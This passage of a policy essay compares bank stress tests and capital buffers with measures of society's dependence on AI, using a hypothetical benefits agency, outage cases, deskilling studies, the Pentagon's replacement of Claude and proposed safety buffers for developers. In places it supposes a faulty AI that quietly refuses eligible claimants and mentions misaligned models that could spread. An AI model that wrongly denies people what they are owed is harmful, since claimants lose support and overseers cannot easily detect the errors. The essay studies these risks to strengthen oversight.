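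$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{largest tolerable backlog}}{\text{new claims a day} - \text{claims staff can decide a day}} = \frac{40{,}000}{10{,}000 - 2{,}000} = 5$$

A weekend outage would do little damage, but a two-week outage would take the agency far past its limit. A five-day outage would affect claimants for longer than five days, because the AI would then have to clear the backlog while keeping up with new claims. That would take another eight days if it could decide 15,000 claims a day.

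More staff would help, but not in proportion to their number.

| Trained staff | Claims decided by hand each day | Daily growth in backlog | Day the tolerance is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10,000 | 0 | Never |
| 200 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 150 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 7 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 4 |

A supervisor could repeat this test every year to see whether dependence was growing. The result would be most informative early on. If the agency went from 250 trained staff to 200, it would go from being able to survive an outage indefinitely to surviving one for less than three weeks. But when the last 50 left, the tolerance would move only from day five to day four, even though nobody would be left to decide claims by hand. A supervisor should therefore track the number of trained staff as well as the number of days.

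The size of the backlog is also a crude measure of harm, because some claimants may be waiting for a small correction while others have no money for food. If no more than a fifth of claims were urgent, the 50 staff could decide all the urgent ones each day and leave the rest. The agency could also make provisional payments to people who had waited too long and correct the amounts later.

### What the cyber stress tests found

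British banks have had to consider similar choices in the Bank of England's cyber stress tests, which are exploratory exercises about disrupted services instead of lost capital. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* summarises the findings.

In 2022 the Bank asked firms that run or use a British retail payments system to work out what would happen if an incident damaged the system's data. It found that firms needed to reduce the harm to customers as well as look for another way to send each payment. For example, a bank could give credit to a customer whose wages had not arrived, and provisional benefit payments could also reduce harm. The Bank also found that firms needed good processes for coordinating with each other during an incident, and people with the expertise to run them.

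In 2021 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee set a tolerance for the payments system as a whole, which was that it should be able to complete important payments by the end of the day they were due. The committee revised this after the 2022 test, because trying to meet the deadline with corrupted data could do more harm than paying late. A benefits agency with a faulty AI could face the same choice between deciding claims on time and deciding them correctly.

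The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. The Bank published its findings in July 2025 and concluded that firms needed to better understand their own role in keeping the financial system stable when services fail, and what happens when they disconnect from the shared systems that process payments and trades. A firm may disconnect to protect itself from an attack elsewhere, but if many firms do so, they can stop services that everyone needs. The FCA confirmed how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when firms give priority to the transactions that matter most for stability.

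Organisations that share an AI model could have a similar problem when disconnecting from it. If the supplier announced that somebody had tampered with the model, each user would want to switch it off immediately. The benefits agency could run safely without it for less than five days.

Since July 2025 the Bank has called these exercises Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests. It invites all systemic firms to take part in rotation, but they can decline. It also invites organisations it does not regulate to act as observers and advisers, and it could involve AI suppliers in this way.

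### Real outages have been much shorter

On 20 October 2026 a power failure took part of Google Cloud's London region offline. The outage lasted 7 hours and 52 minutes and affected 38 products, according to Google's status record, as reported in EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). Revolut, a digital bank, reported problems with card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026), a post by a governance adviser, says that Revolut's service was still partly degraded at 5pm, two hours after Google had closed the incident. An impact tolerance applies to the customer's service, so a firm has to count those extra hours too.

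It is harder to say how far the damage spread. YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) lists Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and HSBC among the banks that the outage disrupted. But EconoTimes notes that Lloyds and HSBC confirmed problems for some customers without attributing them to Google. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters report, also mentions complaints from users of the postal service Royal Mail, which said that its letter and parcel deliveries were unaffected. A supervisor who counted every organisation with a faulty website would have overestimated how many had lost an essential service.

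Three weeks later, Microsoft's email and messaging services failed at about 6pm on 12 November and stayed down into the next day, YAC News reports.

The benefits agency would have got through either outage easily, with a backlog of at most about 8,000 claims after a full day. A customer paying for petrol cannot wait nearly that long, so a bank needs a much shorter tolerance for card payments than a benefits agency needs for claims. The bank may also need a different kind of fallback, because staff cannot approve millions of card payments by hand. Neely writes that the digital bank Monzo has built a completely separate backup bank for this kind of failure.

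These outages are weak evidence of how services would cope with losing an AI model for weeks. Engineers can restore power within hours, but a supplier might withdraw a model for much longer because of a security flaw, a court order or bankruptcy.

### AI as the attacker's tool and AI as the lost service

Regulators have begun to include AI in their operational tests, mostly as a tool for attackers. Yong (2026) explains why in *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. The newest models can find critical weaknesses in software, work out how to exploit them and carry out complex, multi-step attacks, so attackers need less skill, time and money. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 88% of firms expected these abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, according to Business Quarter. Nationally significant cyber incidents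 were already rising, from 89 in 2024 to more than 200 in 2025, according to National Cyber Security Centre figures that Oakes cited in a speech to a London banking summit.

Recovering from a cyberattack is different from recovering from the loss of an AI service. After an attack, a bank has to remove the intruder, check its data and restore its systems, but its staff still know how to do their normal work. If it loses its AI, its data and other systems may be intact, but it needs people or another model to do the work. Even a bank with excellent cyber defences could have no staff left who can assess a business loan without software.

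Yong points out that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses, detect threats and respond to incidents. A bank that relied on a model for this work would lose some of its protection if the model went offline, and criminals might be using a different model to attack it at the same time.

The main recent and planned exercises differ in which of these dangers they cover.

| Exercise | Timing | Scenario | Closest danger |
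|---|---|---|---|
| Financial industry's simulation (SIMEX26) | October 2026 | Disruption to a global cloud provider | Lost service |
| Bank of England's 2026 operational test | Launched April 2026, findings due summer 2027 | Disruption to a cloud provider and other suppliers | Lost service |
| G7 drills | Approved October 2026 | AI cyberattacks on banks | Attack |
| British financial authorities' exercise | Planned for December 2026 | Several incidents at once involving frontier AI | Attack |
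| Bank of England's 2027 operational test | 2027 | Cyber incidents and disruption involving frontier AI | Mainly attack |

Here "frontier AI" means the most capable models available. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body, ran the October simulation, and the Bank aligned its 2026 test scenario with that simulation. Firms can therefore rehearse their immediate response in the simulation and examine the wider effects more slowly in the stress test. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reported that the G7 finance ministers had approved their drills, which participants work through in discussion.

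In the December exercise, the authorities themselves will practise coordinating their responses. The Bank announced this exercise in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, together with the frontier AI scenario for 2027. Business Quarter reports that the 2027 test will also examine how firms and the wider sector restore services, which could include recovering from the loss of a model.

The cloud exercises come closer to testing AI dependence, because a cloud failure can also cut off the AI models that firms use through that provider. But a firm could pass by moving its software, including the AI, to another data centre. To learn whether people could manage without the model, the Bank would have to rule out that move, which it could do by adding a scenario in which a supplier withdraws its model everywhere for a month. The Bank has not announced such a test.

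### When the AI stays online and decides badly

A tolerance based on time or backlog works only if somebody notices that the service has failed. Suppose an update raises the share of claims that the benefits agency's AI gets wrong from 2% to 7%, mostly because it refuses people who qualify. The AI still decides all 10,000 claims every day, so the backlog stays at zero and the agency remains within its tolerance. But it makes 500 more wrong decisions a day than before. After 90 days that adds up to 45,000, which is more than the largest backlog the agency had judged the public could bear.

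By the time the agency discovered the fault, it would have decided 900,000 claims in those 90 days, and it would not know which were wrong. At 2,000 a day, its 50 staff would need 450 days to review them all, and they would have no time for new claims.

The agency could set a second tolerance for quality, such as 5,000 extra wrong decisions. With the faulty update, it would reach that limit on day ten. The British rules allow extra measures of this kind and already tell firms to consider corrupted data in their scenarios. Measuring the errors would be hard, though, while the AI appears to be working.

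Five of the staff could decide a random sample of 200 claims each day without seeing the AI's answers. They would normally find about four errors a day, and after the faulty update they would find about 14, so the agency could discover the problem within a few days. If a smaller fault raised the error rate from 2% to 2.5%, the daily sample would contain about five errors instead of four, and the staff might need more than a month to distinguish the increase from chance. Over a year, that fault would cause about 18,000 extra wrong decisions.

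The check also depends on staff who can recognise a wrong decision. If they had learned the work by watching the AI, they might make the same mistakes and report no problems. A quality tolerance therefore needs some of the same human skill as a plan for outages, but the agency needs it every day, not only in an emergency.

### When every plan uses the same substitute

A firm can set a sensible tolerance, test it honestly and still fail because other firms have the same plan. In an exercise the FCA ran with the Ministry of Defence, about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence worked through a simulated attack on satellite signals and undersea cables. According to YAC News, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in December 2026 that many plans firms had designed on their own failed once the attack began.

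The firms said they wanted more certainty about the threats before spending more on their defences. They understood their own weaknesses but were less confident about spotting those they shared with competitors. The FCA has asked firms to test whether a backup would still work if others switched to the same provider at the same time.

The benefits agency might sign a contract with a rival AI supplier that could decide 8,000 claims a day in an emergency. Its staff can decide another 2,000, which would cover all its claims, so the agency would never reach its tolerance. But if three similar agencies had signed the same contract and the rival could decide only 8,000 claims a day in total, each of the four would get 2,000. Each backlog would then grow by 6,000 claims a day, and all four would reach their tolerances on day seven.

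A public authority could set a tolerance for the four agencies together, much as the Financial Policy Committee did for payments. If each agency had a backlog of 40,000 people, a total of 160,000 would be waiting, and the public might not accept that even if it could accept the delay at a single agency.

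## What could take the place of bank capital?

Nothing could do everything for AI dependence that capital does for banks. For an essential service, the closest counterpart is fallback capacity, especially trained people who can do the work without the AI. But their skills may fade if rarely used, and somebody has to pay their wages even in years when nothing goes wrong. A separate proposal would have AI developers hold safety "buffers", but these would mostly make a disaster less likely and would not absorb its costs.

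### Why capital works for banks

Nagaraj and Lee argue that bank capital has no counterpart for AI agents, because it depends on three properties of financial losses that harm from agents lacks.

Bank capital and losses are both measured in money, so £5 million of capital covers a £3 million loss on mortgages and a £2 million loss to fraud. In a single session, an AI agent might leak a password, send money to the wrong account and break a compliance rule. There is no defensible way to convert these failures into one total, and any total would depend on a value judgement that the number doesn't show.

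Capital also absorbs losses from any source. Risk theorists write this as

$$\rho(X+m) = \rho(X) - m$$

where $X$ is the bank's financial position, $\rho$ the capital it needs and $m$ the cash it adds. Each extra pound reduces the need by a pound. The safeguards around an AI agent don't add up like this. They include human review, ways to undo actions, limits on what the agent can reach, and an off switch. A firm with more reviewers than it needs can't use the surplus to reverse a payment. Reviewers also catch only some harmful actions, and an off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

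Finally, money can repair a financial loss, but nobody can retrieve customer records once a thief has copied them. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only remedy for irreversible harm is to make the action impossible in advance, for example by never giving the agent access to the records. They prove that no budget for detection or reversal can replace this prevention. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action, an assumption that would not hold if a person had to approve every transfer of records.

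### How far the argument applies to dependence

Nagaraj and Lee wrote about agents that do harmful things, whereas dependence does harm when people can't manage without the AI. Their objection about units mostly doesn't apply within a single service. The benefits agency can count both its shortfall and its fallback in claims a day, so if the AI fails to decide 2,000 claims, staff can make up for it by deciding 2,000 by hand. The objection still applies when a supervisor has to compare late benefits with missed cancers.

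The agency's caseworkers can decide claims by hand whether the AI was lost to a cyberattack, a court order or a bankruptcy. But they can't read hospital scans, whereas a bank can use the same capital against any loss. The agency also can't save up fallback capacity as a bank saves up capital. If its staff can decide 2,000 claims a day by hand and aren't needed on Monday, they still can't decide 4,000 on Tuesday.

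Some of the harm from dependence is reversible. The agency can pay a late benefit with interest, though that won't undo an eviction. People can relearn lost skills as long as enough people remain to teach them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that people who delegate decisions to AI may still keep the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Once fallback capacity is completely gone, money alone can't restore it quickly, so Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention also applies to the last stages of dependence.

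### Do unused skills fade?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

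AI may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the cause may have been a heavier workload. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other weaknesses in the study. The patients differed between the two periods, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

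A newer Norwegian trial found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
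| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study's main estimate was a 31% fall, though it counted a different kind of growth. The Norwegian trial may also be a weak test of dependence, because AI gave the experienced doctors no measurable benefit, so they had little reason to rely on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

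Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014, the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Caseworkers might likewise remember how to fill in a form but lose the judgement needed for a difficult claim.

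Laboratory studies suggest that AI's effect on people's skills depends greatly on how they use it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. Their performance depended more on how much they had kept reasoning independently than on how often they had asked. But weaker puzzle-solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they got feedback on how they were using it.

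A new recruit may never learn the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively, and they weren't significantly faster.

None of these studies shows what ten years of routine use would do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies is evidence against a general loss of skill. A supervisor therefore has good reason to test for skill loss, but no reliable estimate of its rate.

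### The benefits agency three years later

Suppose the benefits agency starts with 200 trained staff, enough to run for 20 days without its AI before the backlog exceeds what the public can bear. It keeps all 200 on the payroll, but they stop deciding claims by hand, and each year 15% (an invented rate) of those who still have the skill lose it.

| Years without practice | Staff on the payroll | Staff who can still decide claims by hand | Days until the tolerance is reached |
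|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 | 200 | 170 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 145 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 123 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 200 | 89 | 6.2 |

A supervisor who counted staff would still report 20 days in year 3, although the true figure would be less than eight. The agency would have to retrain 30 people a year to stay at 200.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect of AI use on skill as how well people decide after the AI is removed minus how well they would have decided if they had never used it, so a negative result means lost skill. The agency could estimate this by randomly choosing some caseworkers to keep working by hand, then giving everyone the same test claims without AI. If the manual group decided 95% correctly and the others 88%, the effect would be a loss of seven percentage points. If the agency tested only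 the AI users, before and after, it could mistake the effect of changed rules or harder claims for lost skill.

### A forced change of supplier

In 2026 the US defence department had to replace an AI model it had come to rely on. The model's developer, Anthropic, had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was the first on the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In March, defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered a six-month phase-out. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users were slow to switch because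 they thought Claude was better than the alternatives. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* reported that users expected to spend up to 18 months retraining tools, rebuilding connections to other software and checking that everything still worked. A contractor quoted in Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns* expected a "substantial cost".

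The change went faster than that. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had stopped using Claude by early October. It missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems, according to a Korean account of a BBC report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

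None of these accounts gives the cost in dollars. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the software company Palantir, said replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs Maven, one of the military systems that had used Claude, so it had a commercial reason to make that claim.

The department had months of notice, could keep using Claude while it switched, and could choose from models by OpenAI, Google and xAI. The benefits agency would have neither the notice nor the transition period if its supplier disappeared suddenly. The department also replaced one AI with another, so nobody learned whether its analysts could have worked without AI.

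### Does another AI model count as fallback?

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. A second model helps if one supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws its service, but it helps much less if both models make the same mistakes or run in the same data centre when it fails.

A supervisor could count only the capacity that would be available if every customer needed it at once. The agency's emergency contract with a rival supplier is for 8,000 claims a day, but it would count for only 2,000 because three similar agencies have the same contract. After three years, the agency's 123 skilled staff can decide about 4,900 more, so the agency would fall behind by about 3,100 claims a day and reach its tolerance in 13 days. Before counting even those 2,000, the supervisor should see the agency run live claims through the rival model, because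 having a contract is not evidence that the agency's software and staff can make the switch.

A second model does not preserve human influence. After 20 years of switching smoothly between suppliers, the agency could have a very reliable service but nobody able to challenge a decision. A supervisor concerned with gradual disempowerment would therefore have to set a separate minimum for human capacity, and backup models could not count towards it.

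### Safety buffers for AI developers

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Pranav Mehta (2026) proposes a different kind of buffer for the companies that build the most advanced models. He starts with systems that developers use internally for research, testing and production, because developers often use their most capable models before releasing them, and regulation of that use is weak. One part of his plan would send reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches through a government clearinghouse to expert groups that could respond. The other would set safety requirements using three measures.

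The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

Here $C$ is the computation used to train the model, $A$ is its autonomy, and $R$ is its reach into other systems and users. $A$ and $R$ run from 0 to 1, with the most autonomous system in the industry scoring 1 on $A$ and the most widely deployed scoring 1 on $R$.

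The second, cumulative red-team hours, measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model fail:

$$\text{CRTH} = \sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i$$

Each evaluator $i$ contributes $h_i$ hours, which count for less if the evaluator is less independent (a lower $\iota_i$) or has less access to the model (a lower $\alpha_i$). The third measure, the alignment robustness score, has no explicit formula. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines test results on whether the model, under pressure, still refuses harmful requests, follows policies and uses its tools with restraint.

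Mehta works through a hypothetical Model X, which took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train. If its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, its compute-at-risk is $3.15 \times 10^{25}$, below the $5 \times 10^{25}$ threshold for the top risk tier. But the developer has disclosed too little to establish those values, so the regulator uses the upper ends of their ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is $6.4 \times 10^{25}$, so the limited disclosure moves Model X into the top tier, where the requirements are stricter.

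Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but most of them work for the developer. After weighting, the total is 588 hours, below the required 1,000. The model's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer would have to isolate the model from most outside networks, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, add no users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. Mehta describes all the thresholds as illustrative.

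He carries over six mechanisms that he groups under Basel III, the international bank rules agreed after the 2008 crisis.

| Bank mechanism | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital buffers that rise with risk | More testing, audits and controls for riskier models |
| Stricter rules for systemically important banks | Stricter rules for systemically important AI developers |
| Counter-cyclical buffers, which rise in a credit boom | Requirements that tighten when capabilities advance quickly |
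| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing, safety tests and incidents |
| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency |
| Central banks' technical expertise | A public body with its own machine-learning experts |

Mehta concedes the analogy has limits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI capability has no equivalent accounts that must balance. Investors don't continuously reprice a developer's risk as they do a bank's. AI can change within weeks, so supervisors have less time to think than they do in a credit cycle. No central bank can step in as a last resort if a misaligned system spreads. He also acknowledges that ratios and tiers could provide false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are. He proposes copying what the bank rules do rather than their exact form, and testing the measures in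 pilot exercises before relying on them.

Another weakness is the scoring of autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry. If other developers released much more autonomous systems, Model X's autonomy score might fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute-at-risk would halve, even though the model had not changed. In a boom, each model could look safer because the others had become riskier. Mehta would also track progress on standard tests and whether models crossed preset danger thresholds, which might reveal the rise in risk across the industry.

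Unlike capital, his buffers can't absorb a loss. A thousand hours of testing may prevent a failure, but it can't repair the damage afterwards. In that respect, the buffers are closer to the prevention that Nagaraj and Lee recommend. The buffers also don't measure society's dependence on AI. Reach comes closest, but it reflects how widely people use a model, not how well they could manage without it.

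### Who would keep paying for it?

If each of the benefits agency's 200 caseworkers costs £50,000 a year, an entirely separate reserve would cost £10 million a year, or about £2.70 for each claim the agency handles. A reserve that saved £100 million in a month-long outage would pay for itself if such an outage happened at least once every ten years. The agency can't know how often one will happen, but its managers may find it easier to judge whether once a decade is too pessimistic.

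Bank capital is a source of funding, so a bank can lend the money and earn interest on it while the capital remains available to absorb losses. By contrast, a reserve caseworker with no other duties produces nothing for the agency between outages, and the post looks easier to cut with each year that passes without one.

Mehta argues that safety rules are more likely to survive changes of government if they visibly relax in calm periods. This may suit his testing requirements, since a developer can hire testers again when progress speeds up. Relaxing the requirements for fallback staff would be dangerous, because an agency that lets its experienced caseworkers go may have nobody left to train their successors, whereas a bank can rebuild its capital from a few years of profits.

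The agency could protect the reserve by giving it useful work every day. Its 200 caseworkers could handle appeals and complaints nine days out of ten and decide ordinary claims by hand on the tenth. On any given day, 20 of them would decide 800 claims without seeing the AI's answers. This would take £1 million of staff time a year, and comparing their decisions with the AI's would reveal a small fault in the AI about four times as fast as the 200-claim daily check. Nobody knows whether one day in ten would be enough to preserve the caseworkers' skill. The arrangement would fail if the agency later gave the appeals and complaints to AI, because it would then have to pay for the other nine days too.

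## How would a result be scored when the harm has no price?

A supervisor could score a test of AI dependence by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as hours without a service, injuries, and decisions that nobody could appeal. This avoids having to decide how many lost hours are as bad as an injury, but it doesn't show which of two failures is worse. A combined score could rank them, but the ranking would depend on weights that somebody has to choose. Under either method, a service that works perfectly while people lose control of it would pass unless the test measures that loss of control directly.

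### What a single ratio makes possible

Bank losses are all measured in money, so supervisors can add them up, rank banks by their capital ratios and compare each ratio with a threshold. The ratio still involves judgement. If regulators doubled the risk weight on mortgages, a bank that lends mostly to homebuyers would have a much lower ratio, even though its loans had not changed. But the rules for these weights are public, so outsiders can see where judgement was used.

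A test of AI dependence might find 300,000 late benefit payments, 40 missed cancers and a visa office whose staff can't explain its refusals, and there is no obvious way to add these up.

### Prices for lives and time

Governments already put prices on some harms that have no market price. Economists usually base the value of preventing a death on what people would pay to reduce a small risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the value British transport planners use. The planners also price time. A new junction that saves 10,000 drivers six minutes each per day saves 1,000 hours a day, worth £10,000 at £10 an hour. The planners can then add the value of the lives and hours saved and compare the total with the cost of building the junction.

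The prices vary a lot between countries. In its 2024 guidance, the US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.2 million, several times the British figure.

Prices are especially hard to justify for protections that people can only have collectively, such as human review of benefit appeals. No single claimant's payment could keep the service open, and if researchers asked claimants what they would pay for it, the poorest, who may need it most, could offer the least.

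### Years of healthy life

Health researchers can compare illnesses without pricing them by counting disability-adjusted life years (DALYs):

$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost} + (\text{disability weight} \times \text{years lived with the condition})$$

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. If an AI system misses a cancer and the patient dies 20 years early, the loss is 20 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). If its errors leave 100 people with an injury weighted at 0.1 for two years, the loss is also 20 DALYs. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international research project, uses DALYs to compare conditions as different as malaria and depression.

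The weights can change a great deal. The study once gave blindness a weight of about 0.6, but its 2010 edition, which used a new survey method, cut this to about 0.2. That revision alone reduced the measured burden of living with blindness by two-thirds. DALYs also cover only health, so a wrongly refused visa would score zero unless it made the applicant ill.

### Hours without a service

Telecoms regulators count lost service directly. In *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defined "user-minutes" as the length of an outage multiplied by the number of people it could affect. Companies had to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and reached 900,000 user-minutes, such as one that affected 30,000 people for half an hour. The FCC decided against counting blocked calls instead, because that would undercount the people at risk. An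 outage at 3am blocks few calls, but anyone who needed an ambulance still couldn't phone for one.

Even for a single industry, the FCC needed a list of special cases as well as a count of user-minutes. Companies had to report a 30-minute loss of the equipment that routes emergency calls, however few people it affected. The current rule, *47 C.F.R. § 4.9*, keeps the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes and separately lists facilities for 911 emergency calls and the 988 crisis line.

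One physical count of harm can also fall while another rises. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) compiles incident reports for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Between 2023 and 2024, user-hours lost fell from 3,906 million to 1,743 million, but incidents rose from 156 to 188, and those with a very large impact rose from 77 to 92. Which cause ranks worst also depends on the count. Cable cuts were the most common technical cause in 2024, but faulty software changes caused the loss of more user-hours, 515 million compared with 331 million for cable cuts.

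Some changes in the total come only from changes in what regulators count. The total more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, which ENISA attributed to more reports about "over-the-top" services, such as messaging apps that run over the internet. ENISA also counts an incident in full under each sector it affects, so adding up the sectors would count some hours more than once. An AI outage that hit hospitals, banks and tax offices together would create the same double counting.

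A total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If 40,000 benefit claimants each wait one extra day, the total is 40,000 days, the same as if 400 claimants each wait 100 extra days. But a family is much more likely to lose its home during a 100-day delay than during a one-day delay.

### Scores from one to five

The British government compares emergencies as different as floods and terrorist attacks on a five-point scale. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 95 risks and linked scenarios. Officials score the impact of each from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), considering human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment.

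The steps on the scale are very unequal. "Minor" covered one to eight deaths in an earlier edition (ITPro, *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*), while "moderate" goes up to 200 deaths in the 2026 edition (Infosecurity Magazine, *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*). A score of 3 can therefore represent far more than three times the harm of a score of 1, so adding the scores would be meaningless.

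How officials combine the seven scores also matters. Suppose one AI failure scores 5 for essential services and 0 for everything else, while another scores 3 in all seven categories. The first ranks higher by maximum score, 5 to 3, but lower by average, 0.7 to 3. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register said only that officials combined the seven scores into one. The 2026 guide says that the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which makes low scores elsewhere less likely to offset a catastrophe in one category.

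### Two failures and two rankings

To see how much the weights matter, suppose supervisors test a group of public services against two scenarios. In one, a shared AI model is unavailable for a month. In the other, the model has a hidden fault, and the services also use it to handle appeals. A service-hour is an hour that one person goes without a service.

| | Month-long outage | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
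| Service-hours lost | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Injuries | 40 | 60 |
| Decisions nobody could appeal | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Score if each such decision counts as 10 hours | 2.21 million | 0.80 million |
| Score if each such decision counts as 100 hours | 2.30 million | 3.50 million |

An injury counts as 5,000 lost hours in both scores. The outage looks nearly three times as bad as the fault if a decision without appeal counts as 10 hours, but the fault looks worse if it counts as 100, with the ranking flipping at about 59. More testing can't settle which weight is right, because the supervisors already know exactly what happened in both scenarios.

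Supervisors could avoid the weights by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, as governments do for contaminants in drinking water. British rules allow up to 10 micrograms of lead and 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre, and a supply with too much lead fails however little nitrate it contains. In the AI test, the limits might be 1 million service-hours, 100 injuries and 5,000 decisions without appeal. The outage would exceed the limit on service-hours and the fault would exceed the limit on decisions without appeal, so supervisors would know what to fix in each case.

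Supervisors still wouldn't know whether to fix the outage or the fault first. Dividing each harm by its limit makes the limits act as weights, so the ranking depends on where they are set. The outage is at twice the limit on hours and the fault is at six times the limit on appeals, which makes the fault look worse. If the limit on appeals had been 20,000, the fault would be at only one and a half times its limit and the outage would look worse. Supervisors could rank the scenarios without weights only if one were at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one.

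### When the answer is a set of safeguards

Nagaraj and Lee build separate limits into a formal measure of risk for AI agents. Since leaked records and lost money can't be added together, their measure asks which safeguards would make an agent acceptable, and the answer is a set of possible combinations:

$$\rho(X) = \{\, m \in \mathcal{M} : X(m) \in \mathcal{A} \,\}$$

Here $X$ is the harm the agent would do without safeguards, and $\mathcal{M}$ contains every available combination of safeguards. $X(m)$ is the harm that remains with combination $m$, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains the outcomes that stay within all the limits.

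The benefits agency from the earlier examples could use the same idea. Suppose its backlog must not exceed 40,000 claims during a ten-day outage. The backlog can then grow by no more than 4,000 claims a day, so the agency must decide at least 6,000 of its 10,000 daily claims without its usual AI. It also has to keep at least 50 trained people, so that somebody can overturn a wrong decision.

| Trained staff | Claims they can decide each day | Claims a rival AI model must decide each day |
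|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Fewer than 50 | Under 2,000 | No number is enough |

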